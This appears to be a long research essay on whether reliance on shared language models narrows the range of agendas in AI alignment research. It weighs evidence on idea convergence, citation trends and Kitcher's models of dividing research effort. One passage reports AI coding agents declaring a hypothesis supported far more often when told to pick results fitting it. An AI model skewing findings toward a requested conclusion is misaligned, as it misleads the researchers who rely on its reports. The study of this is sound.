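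The true gap is probably smaller than these distances suggest, because embeddings respond to wording and models tend to phrase things alike. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the gap shrank by about half, to 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. In Deng and colleagues' data, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by a model, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because each came with sensors and a companion app. Two people who both recommended eating plenty of fruit scored only 0.37. The difference between people and the default model remained when ideas were compared by category, but it looked two to three times as large on embeddings.

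Wenger and Kenett also tested whether the developer matters. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for unrelated models. This suggests that switching developers gains almost nothing, but a modest benefit remains possible. They put the test's statistical power at 0.01, so it had almost no chance of detecting a real difference.

### What people do with the suggestions

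Uniform answers narrow a field only if people follow them. Studies that Deng and colleagues review suggest that people find suggestions hard to set aside. Product developers who first saw examples of existing products produced fewer and less novel ideas. In a 2008 experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, participants borrowed from examples even after being told not to. Experts may be more prone to this than novices, because deep knowledge makes their view of a problem harder to change. A researcher who consults a chatbot before she has her own ideas may therefore be swayed by its suggestions even if she tries to be original.

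The early controlled experiments on people working with a model fit this pattern, including Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of story writing. Padmakumar and He also found in 2024 that essays written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had less varied content. But in the 2025 repeat with ten personas, the stories lost no variety, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that collective diversity rose.

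Knowledge partitioning plausibly explains the persona result, since ten personas give a model ten starting points. People who type a short question into a chatbot mostly get answers from its default starting point.

### How far better prompts go

Personas also worked for Deng and colleagues, who gave each of 99 sessions a different description of an ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The sessions then covered 208 combinations, as many as people did. When the descriptions were of 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs, the sessions covered only 164. The researchers think this is because such people often appear together in the training text, which makes a model's ideas for one entrepreneur similar to its ideas for another. Personas need to differ widely from one another, but they don't need to be imaginative.

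Personas also made each session stick more closely to its first ideas, so the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expand them. With both personas and this procedure, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196. The same procedure did not help people, who covered 184 when they used it. A model can therefore produce a more varied set of ideas than a crowd does, if one person plans the whole set and assigns the personas.

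Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested remedies that need no personas. The tasks were to write stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, and each combination of model, task and method produced 150 answers. Telling the model to make its answer stand out from others that the same request might produce raised the average distance between answers by only 0.04 to 0.06. Having the model first plan five broad directions, then dividing the 150 answers equally among them, worked better. Combining the plan with the instruction raised the distance by 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, about seven answers from the combined method were spread as evenly over the possible kinds of idea as all 150 answers to the plain request.

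That is a large improvement for somebody who wants many ideas from one model, but it may do less for a field. Two researchers who separately ask for a plan could get the same five directions, and the experiment measured the spread within each set of answers, not between different users' plans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random from the list. This method has a similar limit, because different users will draw different answers but perhaps from much the same list.

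In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 81 design briefs, from an irrigation system to ways of promoting diversity in a university, and tried 25 prompts on five models from five companies. Many of the prompts led the model step by step through methods that designers use to overcome fixation, but short instructions to be wild or to avoid the usual categories tended to do better. Individual ideas became more novel, but the models still proposed similar solutions, most of them built on digital technology.

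Both results can be true because Carichon and colleagues define novelty as distance from the ideas that models give in response to a plain request. If everyone uses the same prompt, their ideas can all move away from those plain answers and still resemble each other. Wenger and Kenett had less success when they told models to be bold and original and promised 200 dollars for the top score. This raised the average distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between humans. Even an instruction to be bland and soulless raised it slightly, to 0.492.

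What the user asks for may matter more than any such trick. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but for especially rare or unusual requests they were nearly as diverse as those of human poets. If the same is true of research ideas, convergence will affect some alignment researchers more than others. Someone who works on agent foundations and describes an odd problem in detail will probably get some odd suggestions. A newcomer who asks what to work on in alignment will get the usual suggestions and is the least likely to recognize them as common.

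### From products to research

Very little of this evidence concerns research ideas. In most of the experiments, the task was to come up with fitness products, uses for forks, stories, slogans or poems. *Artificial Hivemind* used requests from ordinary chatbot users, drawn from a larger collection in which 58 per cent asked for creative content and about 15 per cent for brainstorming. The briefs in *IDEAFix* on strategies and procedures are somewhat closer to planning a project.

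Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared research ideas from a model with ideas from experts, and Deng and colleagues list this study among those in which models did about as well as people on novelty and quality. Wenger and Kenett mention research ideas as one of the areas in which earlier studies had found sameness. In a small pilot by Xu and colleagues, however, a model rarely gave two AI researchers the same idea. The model worked from their biographies and publication titles, which can work like a persona. Researchers who tell a chatbot about their background may therefore lose less variety than the product experiments suggest, though researchers within one subfield will give it similar backgrounds.

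*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) seems to contradict this worry. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that write and run programs by themselves, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a hypothesis that 73 teams of researchers had already tested on one dataset. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. They conclude that Codex matched the human teams in diversity of methods. Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses, about three times as many as Codex or the human teams.

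The detailed comparison is less favourable to the agents. The researchers recorded 174 choices for every analysis, such as which countries to include, and measured how far each pair of analyses overlapped. The median overlap was about 0.45 between two analyses by people and between two by Claude Code, but 0.70 between two by Codex. Some of Claude Code's variety lies within single runs, because the comparison includes pairs from the same run and an average run contained 53 analyses, against 16 for a human team. There are also signs that its runs resembled one another. Half of them used the 13 countries from the original study of the hypothesis, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and every run of both agents planned to compare alternative sources of immigration data, which none of the human plans mentioned.

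Mixing models from different companies would not always make a group's methods more varied. The median overlap between an analysis by Codex and one by Claude Code was 0.55. At that level, adding Claude Code to a group that uses only Codex would make its methods more varied, but adding Codex to a group that uses only Claude Code would make them less varied. In either case, a human analyst would add more variety than the other agent, since the overlap with people was 0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code.

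Varied methods did not guarantee independent conclusions either. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, though the estimates hardly changed. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

The study's main limitation for alignment is that everyone started with the same question and data. A researcher who asks a model which agenda to join starts without a set question or dataset, so the default starting point is likely to influence the result more.

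## The argument that shared models push out unusual agendas

If most newcomers to alignment ask a chatbot where to start and hear about the same few agendas, the other agendas may run out of people even if nobody argues against them. An agenda with three researchers ends if all three retire or change jobs before anyone joins them.

The argument that this would harm the field has five premises:

1. Alignment researchers consult the same few models when they choose what to work on.
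2. Those models favour well-documented directions.
3. Researchers act on the suggestions.
4. The field will need some of the directions it loses this way.
5. Nothing else restores them.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. The evidence is also uneven, and most of it comes from other fields.

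### Do alignment researchers ask models what to work on?

Most researchers probably use language models by now. In a survey of 322 members of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, an American body, 84 per cent had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and nearly two-thirds used one at least weekly (PolicyViz, 2026). Alignment researchers study these models for a living, so they are unlikely to use them less. But researchers can use models often without asking them what to work on.

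The closest evidence on that question comes from the statements about AI use that authors attach to machine learning papers. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) collected 12,577 of them from submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where 64 per cent of papers had one. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) breaks down 31 statements, of which 25 mention help with language and only 6 mention ideas or brainstorming. In one of the six, the AI occasionally gave feedback on a study idea the author had already prepared.

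Some researchers use AI to help decide what to study. ICLR made a statement on AI use compulsory for its 2027 conference, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found, in a random sample of submissions, uses ranging from grammar checks to agents that planned and ran the experiments. ICLR's sample wording for authors mentions checking "LLM-generated research ideas" for plagiarism, so the organisers evidently expect some submissions to use such ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports using AI to discover topics, identify gaps and brainstorm, though people who study AI research ideation are not typical researchers.

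In one account from AI safety, a researcher who attended a day for drafting a grant proposal recalls that the lead author opened it with ten ideas from ChatGPT. The group worked on those ideas instead of brainstorming as planned, and the final document was almost identical to the chatbot's first answer. The researcher thought the ideas were years out of date and that other teams had already carried them out, but the project got its funding. This account comes from one person who objects to brainstorming with AI in general, and it doesn't show how often such things happen.

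Many researchers say they don't get their ideas from language models. Ninety-five submissions to ICLR 2026 include, word for word, the same sentence stating that the language model had no part in ideation, methodology or experimental design. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on keeping reasoning models safe, also states that language models did not generate its ideas. These denials deserve some weight, but the repeated sentence looks copied, and authors have an obvious reason not to credit a chatbot with their best idea.

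A model can also influence an idea that a researcher sincerely considers her own. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), 28 safety researchers contributed ideas on condition that the concept was their own, but the rules let them use AI assistants to search for papers. If an assistant chose what a researcher read, it had some influence on what she thought of next. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a way of working in which a person supplies the question and agents search the literature, write the code and draft the text. It lists "convergent thinking" among the risks even though the question comes from a person.

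The premise also requires researchers to consult the same few models. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found that fewer than half of its participants wanted disclosures to name the model. The paper suggests this may be because only a few commercial models are widely used and their abilities are roughly equal. Even a few models could keep a field varied, though, if each gave different advice.

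*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) offers some support for this hope. It measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a recent paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which knows the paper, then picks an answer. If the first model had given that answer probability p, the answer counts as −log2 p bits of help, so an answer with a probability of 30 per cent counts as about 1.74 bits. A model that needs K bits on average would come up with the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2 to the power −K.

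Wen and colleagues applied this to 87 deep learning papers from May to September 2026. The best single model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. A mixture that picks at random among Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 55.8 bits, which raises the guaranteed probability by a factor of about 18,000. So the models probably differ in which ideas they can easily reach. But three runs of a single model would also have brought some gain, because a mixture's result depends mostly on the run that needs the least help.

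However, the result is a poor guide to agendas because of how the procedure begins. Every model first works down the same tree of 3,035 deep learning topics and must treat the options at each step as equally likely. The measurement therefore leaves out which topics a model would favour on its own, and those preferences determine which agendas a newcomer hears about. Each target paper had also reached the top of a daily popularity list, so unusual agendas are probably not well represented among them.

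### Popular directions and the companies behind them

Language models learn which research directions are promising from what people have written, and people write most about agendas that already have many researchers. Models also tend to give the typical answer, which adds to the imbalance. In a field with a common test of success, a direction would often become well documented because it works, but much of the text on alignment may exist because companies needed the work for their products.

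A concern more specific to alignment is that the makers of the leading models also do much of the field's research. Arb Research counted 500 or more post-training staff at AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the joint list of open problems in interpretability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* uses Anthropic's agents. A newcomer might ask Anthropic's Claude whether to apply for an interpretability job at Anthropic or work on agent foundations at a small non-profit. She would want to know whether the answer depends on who trained the model.

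A shared model could push out unusual agendas without anyone intending it. Company researchers publish a lot, so their way of describing alignment takes up a good part of the writing on the subject that every model learns from. Developers then train a model to follow a written account of how it should behave, which has to take some position on what a well-aligned model does. A model that has learned to treat its own alignment as following that account may describe alignment in general the same way, which would spread a framing as well as a topic. The people who write and rate example answers about AI safety may also share their employer's outlook.

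This would not be very hard to test. One could write short proposals in the style of each company's published agenda, remove all names, and ask models from several companies to rank them. If each company's models ranked their own maker's approach higher than the other models did, they would be favouring it. Repeating the test with versions of the models from before preference training would help show whether the training text or the later training was responsible. Unless such a test finds a difference, the claim that models favour their makers' approaches is a conjecture, based only on the fact that training could have given them this bias.

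Such a test would miss a bias that the companies share, which could matter more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models and need them to behave well this year, so they all have reason to put most of their staff on faults that they can find and correct in current systems. If their models all presented this work as central to the field, a researcher who consulted all three would get the same advice from each. To look for a shared bias, one could compare the models' rankings with those of researchers from several camps outside the companies. A gap would show that the models differ from these researchers, but not who is right, since the camps themselves disagree.

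The companies' agendas may well deserve a high ranking, because their researchers get the most capable models first and can test an idea on a real system within days. A model that recommends their work might be giving good advice. But the agenda that has achieved the most is not always the one that gains most from another researcher. The 501st researcher in post-training may add less than the fourth in a small agenda, even if post-training is the better agenda. A model that gives everyone the same good recommendation doesn't account for how many people have already received it.

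### Do researchers follow the suggestions?

In short experiments, people borrow from examples even when told not to. Choosing a research agenda is different because it can commit a researcher for years, and she will also listen to supervisors, friends and funders. Two very large studies of published papers look for an effect on science as a whole, and their results conflict.

Hao and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Nature* in January 2026. Papers that used AI methods covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics overall, and the narrowing appeared in all six disciplines they studied and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields. AI use was also associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists, which they measured by counting how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite one another. They did so less when the earlier paper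 used AI.

Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite one well-known result but not each other. Papers in an emerging field usually form a dense web of citations. Among papers that cited the same source, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.51 per cent nearer in content than the closest pairs that did, so some researchers were probably repeating each other's work without knowing it. If alignment research went the same way, an unusual agenda would lose readers as well as recruits.

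This is weak evidence about alignment, however. Hao and colleagues deliberately left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear, and most alignment papers would be excluded too. The tools studied were mostly older ones, and the results for language models are preliminary. Support vector machines and convolutional networks were among the most common tools, and these sort data or recognise images but do not make recommendations. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

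*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers computer science, including the first years of chatbots. It analyses the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. The researchers reduced each paper to the scientific terms it contains and how often each occurs. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. The researchers measured topic diversity as the average distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers from each year.

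In computer science the average fell by 0.016 over the decade, almost in a straight line, as the field concentrated on deep learning and then generative AI. The fall began years before ChatGPT and slowed after 2022, from about 0.0019 a year to about 0.0011. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. The health and life sciences seemed at first to narrow faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 stock terms about licences, ethics approval and similar matters. The clearest change was in vocabulary, where words such as "underscore" became more common and words such as "good" became less common. Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that language models have so far had a limited effect on science as a whole.

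The two studies do not contradict each other. Bekkerman and colleagues follow whole disciplines over time, and the AI papers in Hao and colleagues' data are so few that they could be quite narrow without much effect on a discipline's average.

The computer science result is a serious difficulty for the view that chatbots are already drawing researchers together, but it does not settle the matter for alignment. Bekkerman and colleagues had only three years of data after 2022, which they say limits how much faster the decline could have become but does not rule out a faster decline. On their main assumptions, the data favour no acceleration in computer science by 3.4 to 1, which they regard as moderate evidence. A paper from 2025 may also reflect a choice made in 2023 or 2024, when models were much weaker.

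The measure is also too coarse to detect a change in a field this small. Suppose one computer science paper in a hundred is about alignment. Only about ten of the 100,000 random pairs would then consist of two alignment papers, so the average would barely change even if every alignment researcher moved to the same agenda. A change of framing would be even harder to detect, because it need not alter anyone's vocabulary.

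Another objection is that science is narrowing mainly because of its institutions. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist at New York University, argued in the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that scientists had learned to avoid risk well before they had chatbots. They depend on short-term grants, only about one in ten of their applications succeeds, and their universities judge them by how many papers they publish. He cites a Pew survey in which 69 per cent of scientists said that a focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

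One could make the same case about alignment. A newcomer may choose post-training because companies are hiring for it, whether or not she asks a model. Requarth himself thinks that AI makes the existing problem worse, and a chatbot that recommends the agendas with the most papers and jobs would strengthen existing incentives. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the narrowing a change in the models would prevent. If incentives cause most of it, paying people to pursue unusual agendas would help more than changing how researchers use chatbots.

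### Would the field miss what it lost?

Artificial neural networks are a well-known example of an idea that most AI experts gave up on and later needed. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind had severe limits. For example, a network with one layer of adjustable connections cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no good general way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be unproductive. Through the 1970s most AI researchers in the United States worked instead on programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to this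 shift.

A few people kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well networks with several layers could learn through backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Interest rose and then fell again. It recovered after a multilayer network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and has stayed high since. Today's large language models are all neural networks with many layers.

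A language model trained on the AI literature of 1975 could reasonably have steered a student away from neural networks. The theorems about single-layer networks were correct, and most experts agreed with the advice. The mistake was to infer that the limits of one layer applied to the whole approach. A student who heard the same advice from every source would have had little reason to re-examine that inference.

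The case is weaker evidence than it seems, because neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1975. Another hundred researchers might not have brought success much closer. The field may have needed only a handful of people to keep working on the idea until enough data and computing power became available.

People remember the story of neural networks, like that of the Leyden jar, because the idea succeeded, but most ideas that experts dismiss deserve to be dismissed. The story therefore supports keeping several unusual agendas at a small scale when nobody can tell which one will matter, but it cannot show that any particular one is worth keeping.

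Some invented numbers show how this could make sense even if most of the agendas are bad. Suppose alignment has 20 unusual agendas, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being necessary. On average 19 of the 20 are unnecessary, but there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one is necessary. Putting three people on each would take 60 researchers, which might be worthwhile. If each agenda has only a half per cent chance, the chance of needing any of them falls to about 10 per cent, and the 60 people would probably do more good elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the true chance for each agenda is closer to 5 per cent or half a per cent.

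Pushing out unusual agendas would also do less harm than it seems to if language models could tell good agendas from bad ones, because the agendas they passed over would then mostly be bad. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a related ability. It gave models pairs of AI research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a tool that retrieved papers. Those models are now old, and the paper attributes much to how the ability is elicited, so current models may do far better. But benchmark scores determined which of these ideas was better. Agent foundations has no comparable scores, so a model that learned to predict benchmark results would not necessarily be able to judge work in that field.

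### Would anything bring a lost agenda back?

Neural networks came back after being abandoned, so the claim that nothing else restores a lost direction is too strong. A researcher can pick up an abandoned agenda from its papers, a funder can pay for neglected work, and a surprising result can make people reconsider. Cheap AI labour may also help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* puts the cost of an automated researcher at about 4 dollars an hour, compared with 150 for a human. At that price, someone could afford to try an unfashionable idea that no person wants to spend a year on, if an experiment can test it.

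A more careful version of the premise is that such rescues come too rarely or too late. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the work of Hao and colleagues, predicts that without deliberate intervention, local incentives will probably keep pushing scientists to optimise what they already know. That prediction is about science in general, and some alignment funders deliberately look for neglected work. But alignment's smallest agendas may be unusually hard to revive. If only three people understand an agenda and they have written little of it down, a later researcher has to reconstruct it. Neural networks took 17 years to get from *Perceptrons* to the 1986 result, even though some people had never stopped working on them, and alignment researchers disagree about whether they have that long.

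### Which premises hold

The best-supported premise is that models favour well-documented directions, but the evidence is indirect and comes from how models learn and how similar their answers are on other tasks. The further claim that they favour their makers' approaches is a conjecture. Researchers clearly use a small number of models heavily, and some ask them for ideas, but the evidence that alignment researchers commonly choose their agendas this way is little more than an anecdote.

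Good evidence shows that researchers act on models' suggestions in short creative tasks, but it is a conjecture that they do so when deciding what to spend years on. The best data on computer science show no faster narrowing since chatbots appeared. Alignment research will plausibly need at least one of its unusual agendas, but the probability is a guess and nobody can say which agenda it will be. The claim that nothing else restores lost directions is false as stated, though the weaker claim that recovery is slow is still plausible.

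Shared models probably make it somewhat harder for small agendas to attract newcomers, especially those who have nobody else to ask for advice, and researchers have no reliable way to tell which of these agendas the field can do without. That is a good reason to pay a few people to keep each of the more promising ones going, and to start recording which agendas newcomers choose and who or what advised them. It does not show that language models have already narrowed alignment research, or that researchers should stop using them.

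## The argument that convergence speeds progress

Most researchers who never join a small agenda join a larger one instead, so the field keeps their work. If the larger agenda is also the better one, the field may benefit overall, because people who share a direction can check each other's results and take on problems too big for a group of three.

This argument depends on the premises that a field gets further when more of its people work on the same thing, and that language models concentrate effort on the right directions. If the models favor the wrong directions, convergence could put many people on work that leads nowhere. Even excellent advice could do harm if too many people followed it, unless concentrating effort does help the field.

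### Kuhn's case for convergent thinking

Kuhn (1959) gave a well-known defence of convergence in science in *The Essential Tension*, a talk at a University of Utah conference on scientific creativity. He argued that science needs convergent thinking just as much as "divergent thinking", the ability to reject accepted answers and go off in new directions, which creative scientists were usually thought to need. By convergent thinking he meant work within a tradition that scientists learn from textbooks and mostly do not question. He claimed that a field with such a tradition produces more "tradition-shattering novelties" than a field without shared standards, because no other kind of work focuses so much attention on where a theory has problems.

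Researchers who share a tradition have the same precise expectations, so they all notice the same failures. In alignment, for example, interpretability researchers quickly found the flaws in sparse dictionary learning because many groups had converged on the technique. If only one group had used it, outsiders could have blamed the disappointing results on that group's execution.

But they could do this because they already shared a technique and agreed well enough on what it should achieve to recognise a disappointing result. Kuhn's traditions likewise begin with a striking success. If a chatbot sends people to an agenda without such a success, they will share a focus but may not know which results should worry them. Kuhn's argument therefore gives much stronger support to convergence within an agenda that has working methods than to moving people out of other agendas. He also left room for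 dissent. The tension in his title is between the traditionalist and the rebel, and he adds in a note that, strictly speaking, the professional group must be both, rather than each scientist.

### Dividing ten researchers between two directions

Kuhn does not say how many rebels a group needs. The philosopher Philip Kitcher treated that question as a mathematical problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray pictures or by guessing and building toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so each chemist reasonably chooses them. They all fail, because only the toy models, which nobody tried, would have worked.

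Kitcher sees a similar problem in the history of geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, which gave geologists a good reason to reject continental drift. A few, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

How many people should take the less promising route depends on how the chance of success grows as people join it. Suppose ten researchers can work on direction A or direction B, and exactly one of the two is sound. A is the sound one with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If n people work on the sound direction, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^n, as if each had a separate 20 per cent chance of solving the problem. Work on the other direction never succeeds. The field's chance of success is then

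all ten on A: 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 0.62

seven on A, three on B: 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^7) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^3) = 0.70

The split does better because of diminishing returns. The tenth person on A raises the field's chance of success by only about 0.02, because if A is sound, the other nine have probably solved the problem already. The first person on B raises it by 0.06, even though B is less than half as likely to be sound. An even split puts far too many people on B, but its 0.67 chance of success is still higher than the chance with everyone on A.

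Seven and three is the best split here, and it agrees with Kitcher's general formula. If N people divide between two methods with prospects p1 and p2, the best number for the first method is

N/2 + ln(p1/p2) / 2k

where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. In the example k is about 0.22, and the formula gives 6.9 people on A.

By the same formula, defenders of convergence are right when A is much more likely to be sound than B. In the example, everyone should work on A once its probability of being sound passes about 0.88. Convergence is also better in a very small field. Three researchers facing the original odds have a 0.34 chance of success if they all choose A and 0.31 if one of them chooses B.

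The case most relevant to alignment is a very hard problem. Suppose each researcher on the sound direction has a 2 per cent chance of solving it instead of 20. Ten people on A then succeed with probability 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the seven-three split. When each person has only a small chance of success, the tenth adds nearly as much as the first, so all ten should work on the direction with the best odds. Researchers who think alignment is extremely hard often also want the field to try many approaches. On these assumptions, those two views conflict unless the researchers also think that nobody knows the odds.

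### When a direction needs a critical mass

Diminishing returns may be the wrong assumption for some research. A project that has to build and train its own large model, for example, might need a minimum number of people to produce anything. Suppose a direction yields nothing with fewer than eight people, and with eight or more it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it is sound. Putting all ten researchers on A now gives a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 chance of success. The seven-three split gives 0, because neither group is large enough.

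This is the best case for convergence, but it justifies less convergence than it first seems to. Eight people on A would also succeed with probability 0.63, so the other two could work on anything else without lowering the chance of success. A field of sixteen could put eight people on each direction and succeed with probability 0.9.

Kitcher studies a smoother version, in which progress on a method is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and then levels off. If less than half the field is enough to reach the point where progress levels off, the field should divide. If reaching that point would take the whole field or more, everyone should work on the better method. In between, dividing can still be best, even though neither method then has as many people as it could use.

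In alignment, the agendas with hundreds of people are probably well past any critical mass, so the argument gives little reason to add more. It gives a better reason to merge some of the three-person agendas, if they are close enough to share a project. It also explains why an abandoned direction can be hard to restart even when many people want it back. One person who switches to it achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once, and a funder could do the same by paying for eight positions together.

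### When the odds are wrong

So far the researchers have known the odds. Suppose instead that they believe A is sound with probability 0.7, but a well-informed observer would put A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. Under the original formula and the observer's odds, putting all ten researchers on A succeeds with probability 0.36, and the seven-three split succeeds with probability 0.61. If they had known the observer's odds, they would have put four people on A and six on B, and succeeded with probability 0.68. The mistake therefore lowers the probability of success by 0.07 for the divided field and by 0.32 for the concentrated one.

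In a field without an agreed test of success, the risk of getting the odds wrong is a stronger reason to divide researchers than diminishing returns alone. The split was better by 0.25 with the wrong odds but by only 0.08 with the correct ones, and a defender of convergence could argue that the savings from shared tools outweigh the smaller advantage. Nobody can look up the probability that post-training or agent foundations is the sound approach, and researchers from different camps would give very different figures.

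Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer once someone finds it. In alignment, a group might announce a solution that works only on today's models, and researchers pursuing a different direction would be the most likely to question it.

Urgency can favour concentration, as Kitcher's treatment of rival theories shows. He gives a field a value of u1 if everyone has worked on the true theory and −u1 if everyone has worked on the false one. If the field divides and the dispute gets settled, he gives it a smaller value, u2. Dividing is then better when

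p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

where q1 and q2 are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when it has enough people. With q1 at 0.7, q2 at 0.3 and p at 0.8, the field should divide if settling the dispute is worth more than half as much as having had everyone on the true theory from the start. If the field has to act soon and only a fully developed theory would be any use, u2 is small and it should bet on the favourite.

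### Will researchers divide by themselves?

A field might not need anyone to plan how researchers divide themselves among methods. Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance at the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive because more people share the chance of winning. When a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join it, the chemists spread out in proportion to the methods' prospects. Their selfishness can then serve the field better than if they only wanted to use the best method.

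In the example with ten researchers, this incentive is too weak to make anyone leave A. With all ten on A, each has a 0.0625 chance of winning, while someone who left to work on B alone would have a 0.06 chance. In a field of a hundred with the same odds, about 30 people would settle on B. But they would need to know how many others were working on each direction and to be competing for a prize that everybody awards by the same standard, and alignment researchers have no such standard.

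Researchers may also spread out because they disagree. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), a review of the mathematical models that followed Kitcher's, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences between researchers. People with different training will judge A and B differently, and some will choose B without anyone persuading them that the field needs it. If they all start relying on the same adviser, the field could lose this unplanned spread of effort.

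A shared adviser could preserve the division if it varied its answer. Suppose a model had the correct odds in the example and recommended A to seven in every ten people at random and B to the rest. Ten researchers who followed it would succeed with probability 0.68 on average, nearly as high as with the planned split. Chatbots choose answers partly at random, but the training that makes them give typical answers reduces this variation. A user would also have to accept that the advice might not be the adviser's first choice.

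### Can models tell good proposals from bad ones?

The second premise requires models to recognise good directions. AI agents can already do much of this on gradeable problems, where an automatic score shows whether an attempt succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, starting agents from human-written ideas did not improve their results. Choosing between research directions has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count this choice among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

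The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between alignment proposals. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supports four-month projects in empirical AI safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals. One was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a control procedure had never thought to test. The team added some questions of their own and filtered the list to 45. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI, cut them to three per question, or 135 in all.

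Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people she had not talked to.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgments they made with strong confidence. Agreement across all judgments was 49 per cent after the discussions, so discussion alone did not produce the improvement.

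Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements among the researchers by their main cause. In 23 per cent of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of completion. Both are good reasons to disagree, and one would expect them in a field without a common test of success. But 17 per cent arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because somebody did not know about earlier work.

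For the final test, the team kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The finished test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals address different questions in 74 of the pairs and the same question in the other 18.

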